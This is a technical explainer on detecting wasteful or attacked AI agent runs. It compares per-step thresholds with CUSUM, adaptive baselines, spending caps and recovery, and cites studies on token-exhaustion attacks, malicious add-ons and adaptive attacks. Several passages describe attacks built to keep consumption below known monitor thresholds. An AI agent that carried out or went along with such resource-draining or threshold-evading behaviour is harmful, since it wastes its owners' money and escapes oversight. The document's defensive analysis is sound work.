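The effect varied by model. On this benchmark, the number of calls rose from 5 to 200 with Nemotron 3 Super but only from 5 to 26 with Claude Sonnet 5. On another benchmark, Sonnet 5's requests rose from 29 to about 2,700, so a model that resists the effect on one task may not resist it on others. Because Yu and colleagues selected cases with large effects and simulated the background updates, their figures show what can happen but don't estimate how often it would.

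Checks before the run did little to prevent this. Five scanners that inspect tools for signs of danger flagged none of the 22 tools tested, and four research detectors each flagged between zero and six. These methods examine a tool's description, code or behavior in isolation, but the waste is visible only in the number of calls across a run.

A rule that compares only the tool and its arguments would probably stop the agent after a few checks, but it would also stop an agent waiting for a slow build. A rule that also compares results would work only if successive reports matched after normalization. The growth rule would probably not trigger, because a status report is short.

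One control experiment shows how hard it is to set a limit on the number of checks. The researchers capped the agent at 40 model turns. When the background changes stopped after the first ten, the agent finished normally after a median of 37 calls. When the changes never stopped, it made 40 calls and hit the cap. The counts were so close that they could hardly have been used to distinguish a wait that would end from one that wouldn't.

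In another control, the agent had to wait only for the changes that existed when it first checked. It stopped normally after a median of 22 calls, even though newer changes were still arriving. A fixed target is worth considering whenever an agent has to confirm that a busy system is up to date, because it gives the wait a definite end.

The host can also monitor calls made after the task is complete. If it had verified the channel and message as soon as they existed, it could have allowed a few more calls for a final answer and then paused the run. Counting calls after verified completion would have revealed the waste long before call 200, even though each individual check looked reasonable.

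This approach depends on correct completion conditions. The original checks in the experiment covered the channel and the message but not the background update. If a user needs the update to finish before the agent replies, the task isn't complete and some waiting is legitimate. The host could wait without calling the model. In the 40-turn experiments with continuing changes, 36 of the agent's 40 calls were status checks, so almost all of the extra model use came from waiting.

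## Sustained consumption that stays below the threshold

An agent can waste tokens at every step without repeating a call or causing a jump in prompt length. Suppose a coding agent adds an average of 2,500 tokens to its history per step, and a fault makes its tools return 500 too many at each step. Over 40 steps, the fault adds 20,000 tokens to the history. Because the host resends them at every later step, the agent's total input grows by 390,000 tokens.

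A rule that checks each step separately is unlikely to detect a fault that adds 500 tokens to every step. Ordinary steps vary a lot, since an agent may read a long file at one step and a one-line error message at the next. If the standard deviation is 2,000 tokens, about 40% of ordinary steps are at least 500 tokens above the average. A threshold low enough to catch the fault quickly would stop almost every legitimate run.

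The excess becomes easier to distinguish from random variation as it accumulates. Over N steps the fault adds 500·N tokens, but the random variation in the total grows only as 2,000·√N, because high and low steps partly cancel out. After 16 steps both equal 8,000 tokens. After 144 steps the fault has added 72,000 tokens, three times the variation of 24,000. A monitor that checks only the latest step does not use this accumulated evidence, a weakness that Bourazas points out in course slides on quality control.

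### Adding up small excesses

The standard way to use that evidence is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954). The host keeps a running total S and updates it after each step:

S = max(0, S + x − μ − k)

Here x is the number of new tokens in the step, μ is the average for legitimate steps, and k is the allowance per step for tokens above that average. The monitor acts when S exceeds a limit h. With μ = 2,500 and k = 250, six steps might look like this.

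| Step | New tokens (x) | x − μ − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,100 | −650 | 0 |
| 2 | 3,400 | +650 | 650 |
| 3 | 2,900 | +150 | 800 |
| 4 | 1,500 | −1,250 | 0 |
| 5 | 3,600 | +850 | 850 |
| 6 | 3,200 | +450 | 1,300 |

The allowance brings S back towards zero during normal work. Without the floor at zero, an agent whose first 50 steps used few resources would build up a large negative total, and later waste would have to cancel that out before S could approach the limit.

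A cap on a run's total tokens is CUSUM with μ and k both set to zero. It counts every token, so it has to be high enough for the longest legitimate run. With μ and k above zero, CUSUM counts only the excess over μ + k, so a long run at the normal rate doesn't move steadily towards the limit.

CUSUM also puts a bound on how much excess can go undetected. After each step, the new S is at least the old S plus x − μ − k. Adding this up over N steps shows that S must have risen by at least the total excess minus k·N. If S started at zero and never passed h, the total excess over those N steps is at most

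h + k·N

A rule that allows up to τ tokens above the mean in each step has a corresponding bound of τ·N. CUSUM allows h only once, and after that only k per step.

### A comparison at equal false-alarm rates

A fair comparison has to give both rules the same false-alarm rate. Suppose the owner accepts one false alarm per 10,000 steps, and token use varies independently from step to step, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2,000 tokens.

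For the per-step rule, a normal reading exceeds the mean by more than 3.72 standard deviations once in 10,000 steps, so τ is about 7,400 tokens. The fault raises the average by a quarter of a standard deviation, so a faulty step has to be 3.47 standard deviations above its own average to trigger an alarm. This happens about once in 3,800 steps, and by then the fault has added about 1.9 million new tokens.

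For CUSUM, the usual choice of k is half the excess that the owner wants to detect, which is 250 tokens here. The owner then chooses h from the average run length, the expected number of readings before an alarm. As SAS, a maker of statistical software, explains in its documentation, this should be long while the process is on target and short once it has shifted. Siegmund's approximation gives the average run length as

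(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

where Δ = (excess − k)/σ, b = h/σ + 1.166, and σ is the standard deviation. When there is no excess, Δ is −0.125, and an average run length of 10,000 steps requires h to be about 43,800 tokens. With an excess of 500 tokens, Δ is +0.125 and the average run length falls to about 153 steps. The fault has then added about 76,000 new tokens, a twenty-fifth of what gets past the per-step rule.

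These figures are approximate. Hawkins gives another approximation that is typically within 3%. An owner can redo the example with other settings using the function in R Documentation's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts*, which calculates the values numerically.

The table compares average detection delays for larger and smaller excesses. The last column gives the delays for a CUSUM with a larger allowance and the same false-alarm rate.

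| Excess per step | Per-step rule, τ = 7,400 | CUSUM, k = 250, h = 43,800 | CUSUM, k = 1,000, h = 14,700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 3,800 steps | 150 steps | 520 steps |
| 1,000 tokens | 1,550 steps | 58 steps | 73 steps |
| 2,000 tokens | 305 steps | 26 steps | 15 steps |
| 5,000 tokens | 9 steps | 10 steps | 4 steps |
| 10,000 tokens | 1 step | 5 steps | 2 steps |

The per-step rule detects a jump of 10,000 tokens fastest, so CUSUM is better as an addition to the growth rule described earlier than as a replacement. The smaller allowance detects a 500-token excess more than three times as fast as the larger one, but the larger allowance is faster for excesses above about 2,000 tokens. To choose between them, the owner needs some idea of how much waste is worth detecting.

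Run length matters too, as the bound on undetected excess shows.

| Steps | Per-step rule | CUSUM, k = 250 | CUSUM, k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37,000 tokens | 45,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
| 40 | 298,000 tokens | 54,000 tokens | 55,000 tokens |
| 200 | 1,488,000 tokens | 94,000 tokens | 215,000 tokens |

For runs of up to 38 steps, the larger allowance gives the tighter bound, even though it makes small excesses slower to detect. These bounds count tokens only when they are new, not when they are resent.

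Reducing false alarms also adds less delay with CUSUM than with the per-step rule. Allowing only one false alarm per million steps would roughly double CUSUM's delay in detecting a 500-token excess, from 153 steps to about 300. The per-step rule's delay would rise from 3,800 steps to about 300,000.

### Using CUSUM on real runs

Token use per step doesn't follow a bell curve in practice. Reading a single legitimate document of 50,000 tokens would push S past 43,800 in one step. The owner can prevent this by capping the amount one step can add to S, for instance at 7,400 tokens, and leaving larger jumps to the growth rule.

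Steps aren't independent either. An agent that starts exploring a large code repository may read ten long files in a row, and S will climb even though nothing is wrong. A limit calculated from the formula would cause more false alarms than intended. It is safer to replay legitimate runs, record the highest S in each, and apply the rank formula for false-alarm rates to those values.

Many runs are also too short for S to reach the limit. In a 40-step run, an excess of 500 tokens per step adds only about 10,000 tokens to S after the allowance, far below the limit of 43,800, so the monitor would rarely act before the run ended. The owner could lower the limit and accept more false alarms, or carry S over from one run to the next so that a fault in a shared tool keeps adding to it.

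### Evidence from industrial control

*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) compared per-step rules with CUSUM. Its detectors predicted each sensor reading from a model of the equipment and tested the difference between the two. Most detectors in the earlier work it surveyed tested each reading separately.

Urbina and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and who therefore never triggers an alarm. Every detector would catch 0% of such attacks, so the usual measure, the share of attacks caught, can't rank the detectors. They instead measured how far an undetected attacker could push the system in a given time, and plotted this against the average time between false alarms. For an agent monitor, the equivalent would be to plot the tokens that could be wasted unnoticed in a day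 against the average time between false alarms.

In one experiment, detectors monitored the water level in a tank at a room-sized treatment plant. With a per-step test, undetected attacks could overflow the tank unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were frequent. CUSUM prevented an overflow at a setting that gave about one false alarm every 170 minutes. That rate is imprecise because it comes from eight hours of normal operation, which would contain only about three false alarms.

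CUSUM also did better on data from a large working water utility and in simulations of a power grid, except at thresholds so low that the simulated grid had a false alarm every two or three seconds.

The experiments also showed the limits of testing a monitor only on known attacks. In an early trial on the plant's acidity control, CUSUM with a simple linear model detected every attack. When the researchers designed attacks to stay below the threshold, the water became acidic enough to damage equipment in under three minutes, even with a more detailed linear model. With a nonlinear model, this took over five minutes, because the model's predictions left less room between normal and suspicious readings.

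Better predictions would also shorten detection delays for agents. If separate baselines for each tool halved the standard deviation in the earlier example to 1,000 tokens, h could fall from 43,800 to about 13,100 at the same false-alarm rate. The average delay in detecting a 500-token excess would then fall from 153 steps to 49.

However, agents are much harder to predict than water tanks. The level in a tank follows from how much water flows in and out, but no comparable law determines how many files an agent should read. The ranking of the two rules probably still holds for agents, since it follows from the mathematics, but the size of the improvement may differ.

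### When legitimate runs have different averages

So far, μ has been the same for every run. In practice, some tasks need longer files and fuller answers, so a legitimate run can stay above the overall average from beginning to end, and CUSUM would treat it the same as a faulty run.

Suppose the averages of legitimate runs have a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens per step, or 40% of the overall average of 2,500. About 31% of legitimate runs would then average at least 3,000 tokens per step, which is the average of a typical run with the fault. Any of these legitimate runs would trigger the CUSUM within about 150 steps, if it lasted that long.

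Waiting longer within a run doesn't solve this. After 100 steps, variation between steps leaves an uncertainty of only 200 tokens in the run's average use per step, and after 10,000 steps only 20. The host would know that average almost exactly, but not whether the task required that much.

Comparing many runs can help, because expensive tasks and cheap ones balance out. If runs have a spread of s and waste raises all of them by e, the average of n runs has a standard error of s/√n. For the excess to equal three standard errors, the owner needs

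n = (3·s/e)²

With a 40% spread, detecting a 20% excess takes 36 runs, a 10% excess takes 144, and a 50% excess takes 6.

Thirty-six runs is a minimum, because the expected excess would then lie exactly at the alarm limit and the monitor would detect it only about half the time. A 90% chance of detection would take about 74 runs. The formula also assumes that the owner knows the legitimate average exactly. If the owner estimated that average from a baseline sample the same size as the monitored one, reaching three standard errors would take 72 runs in each group.

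A narrower reference class reduces the number of runs needed to detect an excess. For a job that repeats the same task every night, the spread might be close to the factor of 1.34 that Smékal measured between repeats. A 20% excess would then reach three standard errors after about 23 runs.

The host can also apply CUSUM with one reading per run instead of one per step. With the 40% spread and an allowance of 10%, the delay can average 29 runs if the owner accepts one false alarm per 740 runs. At one false alarm per 100,000 runs, the delay would be about 67 runs. The owner doesn't have to decide in advance how many runs to collect, or guess when the waste began.

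Pooling works only if the pooled runs have the same waste. If a faulty tool affects one run in ten and raises its use by 20%, the average over all runs rises by only 2%, and detecting that would take 3,600 runs. Grouping runs by tool, model version or customer keeps the affected runs together. But each extra grouping, like each extra monitoring rule, adds false alarms.

An alarm on pooled runs shows that a group of runs has become more expensive, but it doesn't identify which run to stop. Someone then has to find out whether the cause is a fault, an attack or harder tasks. By the time the alarm goes off, the runs that supplied the evidence have finished and the owner has paid for them.

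### Baselines that keep learning

A pooled comparison needs a baseline, and many monitors update theirs automatically. A common method moves the baseline part of the way towards each new reading:

new baseline = old baseline + λ × (today's use − old baseline)

The learning weight λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.1, the baseline closes a tenth of the gap each day.

Suppose use grows by 1% a day. The baseline lags behind, and the gap settles at 1% divided by 0.1, or 10%, however long the growth continues. Use doubles in 70 days and reaches about 38 times its starting level after a year, but a monitor that acts at 20% above the baseline would never trigger.

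A smaller weight detects this growth but adapts more slowly to legitimate changes. The table assumes a threshold of 20% above the baseline. Its last column shows what happens when use rises by 50% overnight for a legitimate reason, such as a new model that uses more tokens.

| Baseline | Alarm on growth of 1% a day | Repeated alarms after a legitimate 50% rise |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | Never | About 7 days |
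| λ = 0.01 | Day 21 | About 69 days |
| Fixed | Day 19 | Until someone resets it |

CUSUM has the same weakness if μ keeps adapting. In the case with λ = 0.1, each excess it adds would be at most 10%, so an allowance of 10% would cancel it.

The owner can avoid this by keeping a fixed baseline alongside the adaptive one. The adaptive baseline detects sudden changes, and the fixed one shows how far use has moved since someone last checked it. When a model update legitimately raises use, a person can review a sample of runs and approve a new fixed baseline. This takes some work, but it limits how much use can grow before someone decides whether the growth is acceptable.

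Resource use often grows for good reasons, such as more customers or longer tasks. Measuring use per completed task corrects for customer growth. Longer tasks are harder to correct for, and they look the same as slowly increasing waste unless someone examines the work.

### Overlap between attacks and legitimate runs

An agent's consumption can also stay within the normal range during an attack. Zhang and colleagues tested six models against an adaptive attack, which adjusts to how the run is going. They measured each run's total input as a multiple of the input to its first call.

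| Model | Legitimate median | Legitimate maximum | Attack median | Attack maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 208.7 | 440.2 | 7,143.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.2 | 37.8 | 331.1 | 331.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.3 | 133.2 | 118.8 | 118.9 |
| Mistral Large | 23.7 | 26.4 | 269.2 | 2,588.3 |
| Nemotron-120B | 55.1 | 59.3 | 1,426.2 | 1,426.6 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1,010.7 | 1,144.8 |

On Llama-3.3-70B, every attack run used less than the highest legitimate run. Any threshold on this measure that caught an attack run would also have stopped at least one of the ten legitimate runs. On four of the other models, every attack run used more than every legitimate run, and on GPT-4o the two groups partly overlapped.

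The separation on those four models may be partly due to the small samples. Each had only five legitimate runs, compared with ten for Llama, and a larger sample would be more likely to include a run with high consumption. An owner with thousands of legitimate runs should expect more overlap than the table shows.

Even on Llama, a randomly chosen attack run would have a higher total than a randomly chosen legitimate run about 89% of the time. Comparing pooled runs could therefore still work here, although a threshold on single runs would fail.

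Total resource use can also look normal when individual steps don't. In a replay of one recorded adaptive attack, the growth rule acted at step 2.

Adaptive attacks also tended to cost less than direct ones. Among runs with a list price, the median cost was $0.083 for adaptive attacks and $1.293 for direct attacks. The median adaptive attack still cost more than three times as much as the most expensive legitimate run ($0.025).

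In another test, Zhang and colleagues matched attacks with legitimate runs that had the same number of steps and tool calls. On each of two models, they did five runs of each of three attack types and five legitimate runs. All 40 runs completed the task. Average attack costs were between 0.88 and 1.31 times the average legitimate cost, so one type of attack cost less than the legitimate runs on one of the models.

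Prompt caching roughly halved costs on one model and hardly changed them on the other, but it did not separate attacks from legitimate runs on either model.

This overlap partly reflects the design of the test. Attacks usually increase consumption by making a run longer, and matching the number of steps prevents that. The averages come from only five runs each, and Zhang and colleagues don't report the spread between runs, so the difference between 0.88 and 1 could be chance. The test still shows that a short attack can consume about as much as useful work. If the true excess was 31% and the spread was 40%, pooling about 15 runs could detect it, but no monitor of consumption alone would detect an attack that consumes less than normal.

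### Sequences built around known thresholds

A harder test assumes, as Urbina and colleagues did, that the attacker knows every threshold. Zhang and colleagues built seven sequences using full knowledge of their system's moderate settings and replayed them offline. Six kept prompt growth below the growth rule's limits, and the seventh exceeded them as a control. The system stopped all seven, with leakage of at most $0.105.

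The growth rule handled the control sequence. Of the other six sequences, one was built to test the limit on prompt size, four to test the limits on tool use, and one to test the spending limit. This supports using several kinds of limit together, because a sequence that stays below one may exceed another.

The maximum of $0.105 depends mainly on the $0.10 spending limit the owner chose. The extra $0.005 came from a call that was already under way when the total passed the limit.

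The result also depends heavily on the tool-use limits, and the moderate version of those limits stopped all 60 of the longer legitimate workflows described earlier. If an owner loosens the limits for long tasks, the same sequences may no longer stop at $0.105. Seven offline sequences also can't cover everything an attacker might do.

Runs can also stay just below every limit. Runs that cost $0.09 each would never trigger the $0.10 limit, although the median legitimate run cost only $0.014. A thousand of them would cost $76 more than a thousand runs at the median. To detect this, a monitor would have to combine evidence across runs, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test one that does.

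### Threefold increases in a working agent

In *Clawdrain*, Dong and Lu (2026) measured resource use in a complete installation of the OpenClaw agent, with models accessed through their commercial interfaces. They compared normal requests with requests that used a malicious add-on at three strengths. The table shows median costs at list prices.

| Model | Normal request | With the add-on | Relative cost |
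|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.008 | $0.021 to $0.023 | 2.75 to 2.92 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.187 | $0.743 to $1.011 | 3.97 to 5.41 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.019 | $0.081 to $0.286 | 4.18 to 14.79 times |

Total input rose by similar factors, to between 2.74 and 16.40 times the normal amount. Zhang and colleagues quote 6 to 7 times, from an earlier version of the study. The newer range is wider and shows how much the effect depends on the model.

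Most of the extra cost came from additional model calls that processed the history again, not from very long answers. Median output stayed between 567 and 5,333 tokens, while median input ranged from about 57,000 to 310,000. In two representative runs, the agents made six and nine more model calls than normal.

The ratios don't isolate the effect of the add-on, because the normal requests were comparable everyday tasks, not step-by-step copies of the same work. The highest Claude figure is less certain than the others because the agent compacted its history during that test, so Dong and Lu had to combine two token counts. That condition was also the only one that didn't return the expected result, so the Claude requests that used the most tokens produced nothing useful.

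In the other eight conditions, the user got the expected answer. Whether the user could also have noticed the repeated tool calls depends on the interface. A chat window may show them, and a terminal may replace them with short progress messages. A scheduled run may show nothing while it runs, although the calls still appear in its logs and usage records.

A threshold at three times the median cost of a normal request would catch the Claude and Gemini conditions but miss all three DeepSeek ones. A single limit in dollars would do worse. At $0.10, it would stop a normal Claude request but let a DeepSeek request cost more than four times what it did with the add-on.

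With a separate baseline for DeepSeek and similar tasks, even one run with the same increase would stand out, because an extra 175% is more than four times a 40% spread between runs. The increase could easily go unnoticed if the baseline mixed tasks that use few resources with tasks that use many.

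## What tight and loose settings cost

Calibration can produce a chosen false-alarm rate, but the owner still has to choose the rate, and that depends on what each kind of error costs. If a false alarm only adds a line to a log, a high rate may be harmless. If it destroys an hour of work, even a low rate may be too expensive. To compare two settings, the owner can estimate the expected daily cost of each:

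L·f·F + W·m·M + W·(1−m)·D

The first term is the cost of false alarms, where L is the number of legitimate runs a day, f the false-alarm rate per run and F the average cost of a false alarm. The second is the cost of misses, where W is the number of wasteful runs, m the share that the monitor misses and M the average waste in each. The third is the cost of the wasteful runs that the monitor detects, where D is the average leakage that still occurs in each.

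### A worked example

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, of which 5 are wasteful. A false alarm costs $8, and a wasteful run costs $150 if missed or $10 if detected. These figures are invented.

| | Tight setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 0.1% |
| Share of wasteful runs missed | 10% | 60% |
| Cost of false alarms | 200 × $8 = $1,600 | 10 × $8 = $80 |
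| Cost of misses | 0.5 × $150 = $75 | 3 × $150 = $450 |
| Cost of detected cases | 4.5 × $10 = $45 | 2 × $10 = $20 |
| Expected daily cost | about $1,720 | about $550 |

The loose setting misses six times as many wasteful runs as the tight one but costs less than a third as much, because false alarms account for 93% of the tight setting's cost. If each miss cost $1,500, the tight setting would be cheaper, at about $2,395 a day compared with about $4,600 for the loose one.

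The tight setting detects 2.5 more wasteful runs than the loose one but produces 190 more false alarms. Each extra detection comes with 76 more false alarms, which cost $608 in total. The tight setting is therefore worth choosing over the loose one only if a miss costs at least $608 more than a detected case. A detected case costs $10 here, so a miss must cost at least $618.

Other inputs can also change which setting is cheaper. If each miss costs $150, the tight setting is cheaper when a false alarm costs less than $1.84 or when at least 22 runs a day are wasteful. Few owners know how many of their runs are wasteful, so the second condition is uncertain. At 100 wasteful runs a day, the tight setting would cost about $3,980 and the loose one about $9,480.

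The estimates only have to be good enough to rank the settings. In this example, an owner who believes a miss costs between $50 and $400 should choose the loose setting, wherever in that range the true figure lies. But the average cost of a miss is easy to underestimate because a few large losses can account for most of it. If 99 misses cost $20 each and one costs $13,000, the average is about $150. An owner who had seen only 20 of those misses would probably not have seen the expensive one and would put the average at $20.

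### What a wrong stop loses

Studies of coding agents give some idea of what a company loses when a monitor stops a useful run. The monitors in these studies stop runs that seem likely to fail rather than wasteful ones, but a wrong stop loses the same work in both cases.

A simple rule in *BAGEN* (2026) stops a run when the agent's model predicts that it can't complete the task. The rule saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 saved the most tokens but also had the highest rate of wrong stops, at 6.6%. Claude Opus saved 28% and had a wrong-stop rate of 2.2%.

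Restarting a stopped run doesn't necessarily recover the loss. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) used 147,002 recorded coding runs to simulate rules that stop a run after 20,000 tokens and restart from scratch. Both attempts shared one token limit, so with a limit of 75,000, the new attempt had 55,000 tokens left and had to explore the code again.

Restarting runs that a predictor scored below the median lowered the success rate by 4.6 to 8.1 percentage points compared with letting every run continue. Letting runs continue produced more successes with fewer tokens in 216 of 224 combinations of agent, token limit and threshold. The predictor's scores partly distinguished hard tasks from easy ones, but they were no better than chance at predicting which attempts at the same task would succeed.

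*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) shows that a monitor's accuracy alone doesn't determine whether restarting runs helps. Suppose half of all runs would succeed, and the monitor classifies 90% of each group correctly. Out of 100 runs, it stops 45 that would have failed and 5 that would have succeeded. If none of the 50 replacement runs succeeds, the company loses 5 successes. If 80% of them succeed, it gains 40 and loses 5, a net gain of 35. The paper reports the same range, from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 35, for a monitor with accuracy fixed at 90%.

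In an analysis of 194 real runs on 19 coding tasks, restarting after 16 model calls appeared to raise one model's success rate by 2.29 points, but the whole gain came from a single failed attempt on one task. Restarting lowered another model's success rate by 42.29 points. An owner who uses a few restarted runs to estimate the effect of a stop could therefore mistake a loss for a gain.

### Adding a hard cap

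If the company caps the loss from each missed run at $30, the daily cost of the loose setting falls from $550 to $190. The daily cost of the tight setting falls only from $1,720 to $1,660, because the cap doesn't reduce false alarms.

With a cap this low, the detector no longer pays for itself. Five wasteful runs at $30 each would cost $150 a day without a detector. The loose detector reduces that by $40 but adds $80 in false-alarm costs. It saves money only if the cap lets a wasteful run cost more than $50.

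This assumes that the cap never stops legitimate work. If the $30 cap also stopped 50 long but legitimate runs a day, at $8 each, using the cap alone would cost $550 a day. A $100 cap that stopped none of them would cost $500 a day alone, or $400 with the loose detector. Adding a detector can therefore make a cap high enough for long runs affordable, while the cap limits the loss from waste the detector misses.

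A cap can fail when several agents draw on the same budget at once, because each may check the balance before the others have recorded their spending. In Khan's tests, a version without proper coordination exceeded its limit in all 30 runs, while three coordinated versions never did.

Reserving money before each call prevents overspending but can tie up funds. Khan estimates that a company that prepays for 1,000 sessions a day, at an average of 50 cents each, would have to set aside $3,000 a day under the default method but would spend only $500. An adaptive estimate typically reserves about twice the actual cost. Counting tokens with the provider's tokenizer brings the reservation close to the actual cost but adds roughly one to two seconds to each call.

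A cap on each run also doesn't limit the total when many runs stay just below it. An account-wide limit does, but reaching it stops everyone's work. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), a mathematics paper produced using AI agents, reports that an account spending limit made 29 agent runs fail, 12 of them partway through and 17 within seconds of starting. Saved files reduced the damage, because new agents could complete the partial work and only the unfinished items had to run again.

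Zhang and colleagues recommend limits at several levels. The provider can set a ceiling for the account, the company can divide it among applications, and users can set lower limits for their own tasks. Someone at a lower level can tighten an inherited limit but can't raise it.

### Costs missing from the formula

The formula counts every false alarm as $8, however many there are, but many false alarms can make people ignore real ones. The tight setting in the example produces about 200 false alarms a day and only 4 or 5 real alarms. If the monitor only sends alerts and staff ignore half of them, the daily cost of the tight setting rises from $2,395 to about $4,950, with misses at $1,500 each. That is more than the loose setting costs if staff respond to every alert.

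An average can also hide which runs the monitor interrupts. Suppose 190 of the 200 false alarms stop simple lookups at a cost of $1 each, and the other 10 stop research runs at $141 each. The average is still $8, but exempting the research runs would remove 88% of the cost and only 5% of the false alarms. Jain and Vedam make the same point about monitors in general, that an error matters in proportion to the difference between the two possible actions.

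The formula treats the number of wasteful runs and the share missed as fixed, but an attacker who works out the threshold can raise either one by starting more wasteful runs or keeping more of them below the threshold. CUSUM limits how much excess use can go unnoticed in each run, but not the number of runs. An owner who expects attacks should therefore compare settings by the worst result an attacker could achieve under each, as well as by past averages.

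Some attackers may want the monitor to stop the run. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attack that exhausts a limited budget can prevent the user's task from finishing. If a correct alarm stops the run, the user loses the task as well as the tokens already spent, so the owner should include the lost task in the cost of a detected case.

### A limit that rises with verified progress

A spending limit can start low and rise when the host verifies that the agent is making progress. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 24 workflows with one model, Mistral Small 4. Each workflow had ten milestones the host could check. One policy kept the limit at $0.10. The other raised it to $0.13 after seven verified milestones and to $0.16 after all ten, which left money for the final answer. Claims of progress by the agent or its tools didn't raise the limit.

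The researchers ran every workflow once under each policy, with their other monitoring rules switched off. The last row of the table shows the total cost divided by the number of successes.

| | Fixed limit | Rising limit |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Runs stopped before completion | 9 | 0 |
| Runs with tool failures | 2 | 2 |
| Mean cost per run | $0.099 | $0.113 |
| Cost per success | $0.183 | $0.123 |

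The fixed limit lowered the cost per run but raised the cost per success by about 50%, because the company would still pay for the nine runs that the limit stopped. The rising limit added 32 cents to the total bill and produced nine more successes, at less than 4 cents each.

The rising policy's advantage depended heavily on run order. The provider could reuse cached text from a workflow's first run in its second, which made the second run cheaper. The fixed policy succeeded in 4 of 12 workflows when it ran first and in 9 of 12 when it ran second. The rising policy succeeded in 11 of 12 in either position. A spending limit based on runs that benefited from caching may be too tight when the cache is empty.

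The fixed limit of $0.10 was also a weak baseline. The median run under the rising limit cost $0.114, so a typical workflow needed more than the fixed limit allowed. The researchers didn't test a fixed limit of $0.16, which might have allowed just as many successes. The rising limit would still save money on runs that make no verified progress, because it would stop them at about $0.10 instead of $0.16. But the trial included only legitimate workflows, so it didn't measure that saving.

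An earlier test used 12 workflows and another model, GPT-OSS-120B. The rising limit stopped none of them, and nine succeeded. When the researchers replayed the same recorded actions with a fixed $0.10 limit, seven succeeded and the limit stopped two before they finished. The fixed limit did worse here too, but by a much smaller margin.

### Token budgets under attack

The token-budget system from Chen and colleagues had little effect on legitimate work. On 127 tasks, they compared an agent using the system with one that had the same task plan, model and tools but no budgets, progress checks or recovery. With a Qwen model, both agents succeeded on 76% of tasks, and the system increased token use by 0.2%. With a DeepSeek model, success rose from 83% to 86% and token use fell by 1.4%. Results for individual domains varied more, but they come from few tasks. The largest gain with Qwen, ten percentage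 points on airline tasks, was two tasks out of 20.

The system saved very different amounts under three simulated attacks. The table gives average token use per task with Qwen at the highest intensity of each attack. The last column compares the saving with the extra tokens each attack caused above the unprotected agent's usual 179,400.

| Attack | Without the system | With the system | Reduction | Share of extra tokens avoided |
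|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large tool outputs | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 76.9% | 96% |
| Padding that stays in the history | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 65% |
| False timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 29% |

The reduction for false errors is small partly because the attack raised the unprotected agent's token use by only 22%. Even a perfect defense would have cut the total by less than a fifth.

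Lower token use didn't always mean better value. Under the heaviest padding attack, the protected agent succeeded on 43% of tasks, compared with 57% for the unprotected agent. It also used more tokens per success, about 495,000 compared with 482,000. The system saved about 442,000 tokens for each successful task it lost, or 44 cents at $1 per million tokens. Few companies would give up a completed customer request to save that amount. At the three lower attack intensities, the protected agent's success rate matched or slightly exceeded the unprotected agent's.

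When false errors were most frequent, the protected agent succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 43% without protection. But with DeepSeek, protection lowered the success rate at the highest intensity of both the padding and error attacks. The savings on large tool outputs were more consistent, at about 74% with DeepSeek.

### Letting stopped runs recover

Much of the protected agent's success under attack depended on its ability to resume after a stop. Chen and colleagues set aside 10% of each run's total token cap for recovery and allow at most three attempts. Nothing refills this reserve, so an attacker can't gain more tokens by causing repeated interruptions.

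Before resuming, the host checks the business records to see which actions took effect. If a refund went through just before the interruption, the agent doesn't issue it again. The host then builds a new prompt from verified facts, leaves out tool results it has withheld as suspect, and lets the agent continue the interrupted subtask. Raising the original budget would leave the padding in the history, and the company would keep paying for it.

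The next table combines all intensities of each attack and uses the Qwen model.

| Attack | Success with recovery | Success without recovery | Interrupted subtasks completed after recovery | Share of reserve used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large tool outputs | 64% | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| Padding that stays in the history | 58% | 21% | 77% | 39% |
| False timeout errors | 55% | 31% | 59% | 32% |

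Without recovery, the system would have limited spending but failed most of the tasks. Recovery worked best after a very large tool output, which occurred at most once per task, so one fresh start usually solved the problem. The false errors, however, could recur after the agent resumed. Even with recovery, the success rate stayed well below the 76% that the same agent achieved on ordinary tasks.

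Saved work also helped in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, where Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict which coding runs would fail and tested it at several false-alarm targets. At the tightest target, the model was allowed to stop about 5% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded, and it saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens across four agents.

At a target of 25%, stopping runs without retrying them would have cut one agent's success rate from 66.6% to about 50%. Restarting from scratch after each stop brought the rate to 66.8%. When the new attempt could also inspect and reuse the code changes from the stopped run, success rose to 71.8%. The agent could ignore those changes if they looked wrong, and it didn't receive the earlier conversation.

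The new attempts had a fresh budget, unlike those in the simulations by Srinivasan and colleagues, which may explain why restarting from scratch did no harm here. At a target of 10%, restarting with saved changes raised success by 3 to 4 points on three agents, but it also raised token use by 20.5% to 36.9%. A company that wants a lower bill would choose the 5% target and accept a few lost runs, while one that mainly wants more completed tasks might accept more false alarms and pay for the restarts.

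### Choosing a response

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the host responds, so the owner has to choose the response and the threshold together.

| Response | Cost when the alarm is false | What a wasteful run can still spend |
|---|---|---|
| Warn someone | A person's attention | Anything up to the cap, until someone acts |
| Slow the run | A later result | Less per hour, but the same per step |
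| Pause for approval | A person's attention and a delay | Nothing more unless someone approves it |
| Stop | The unfinished work | Nothing more |
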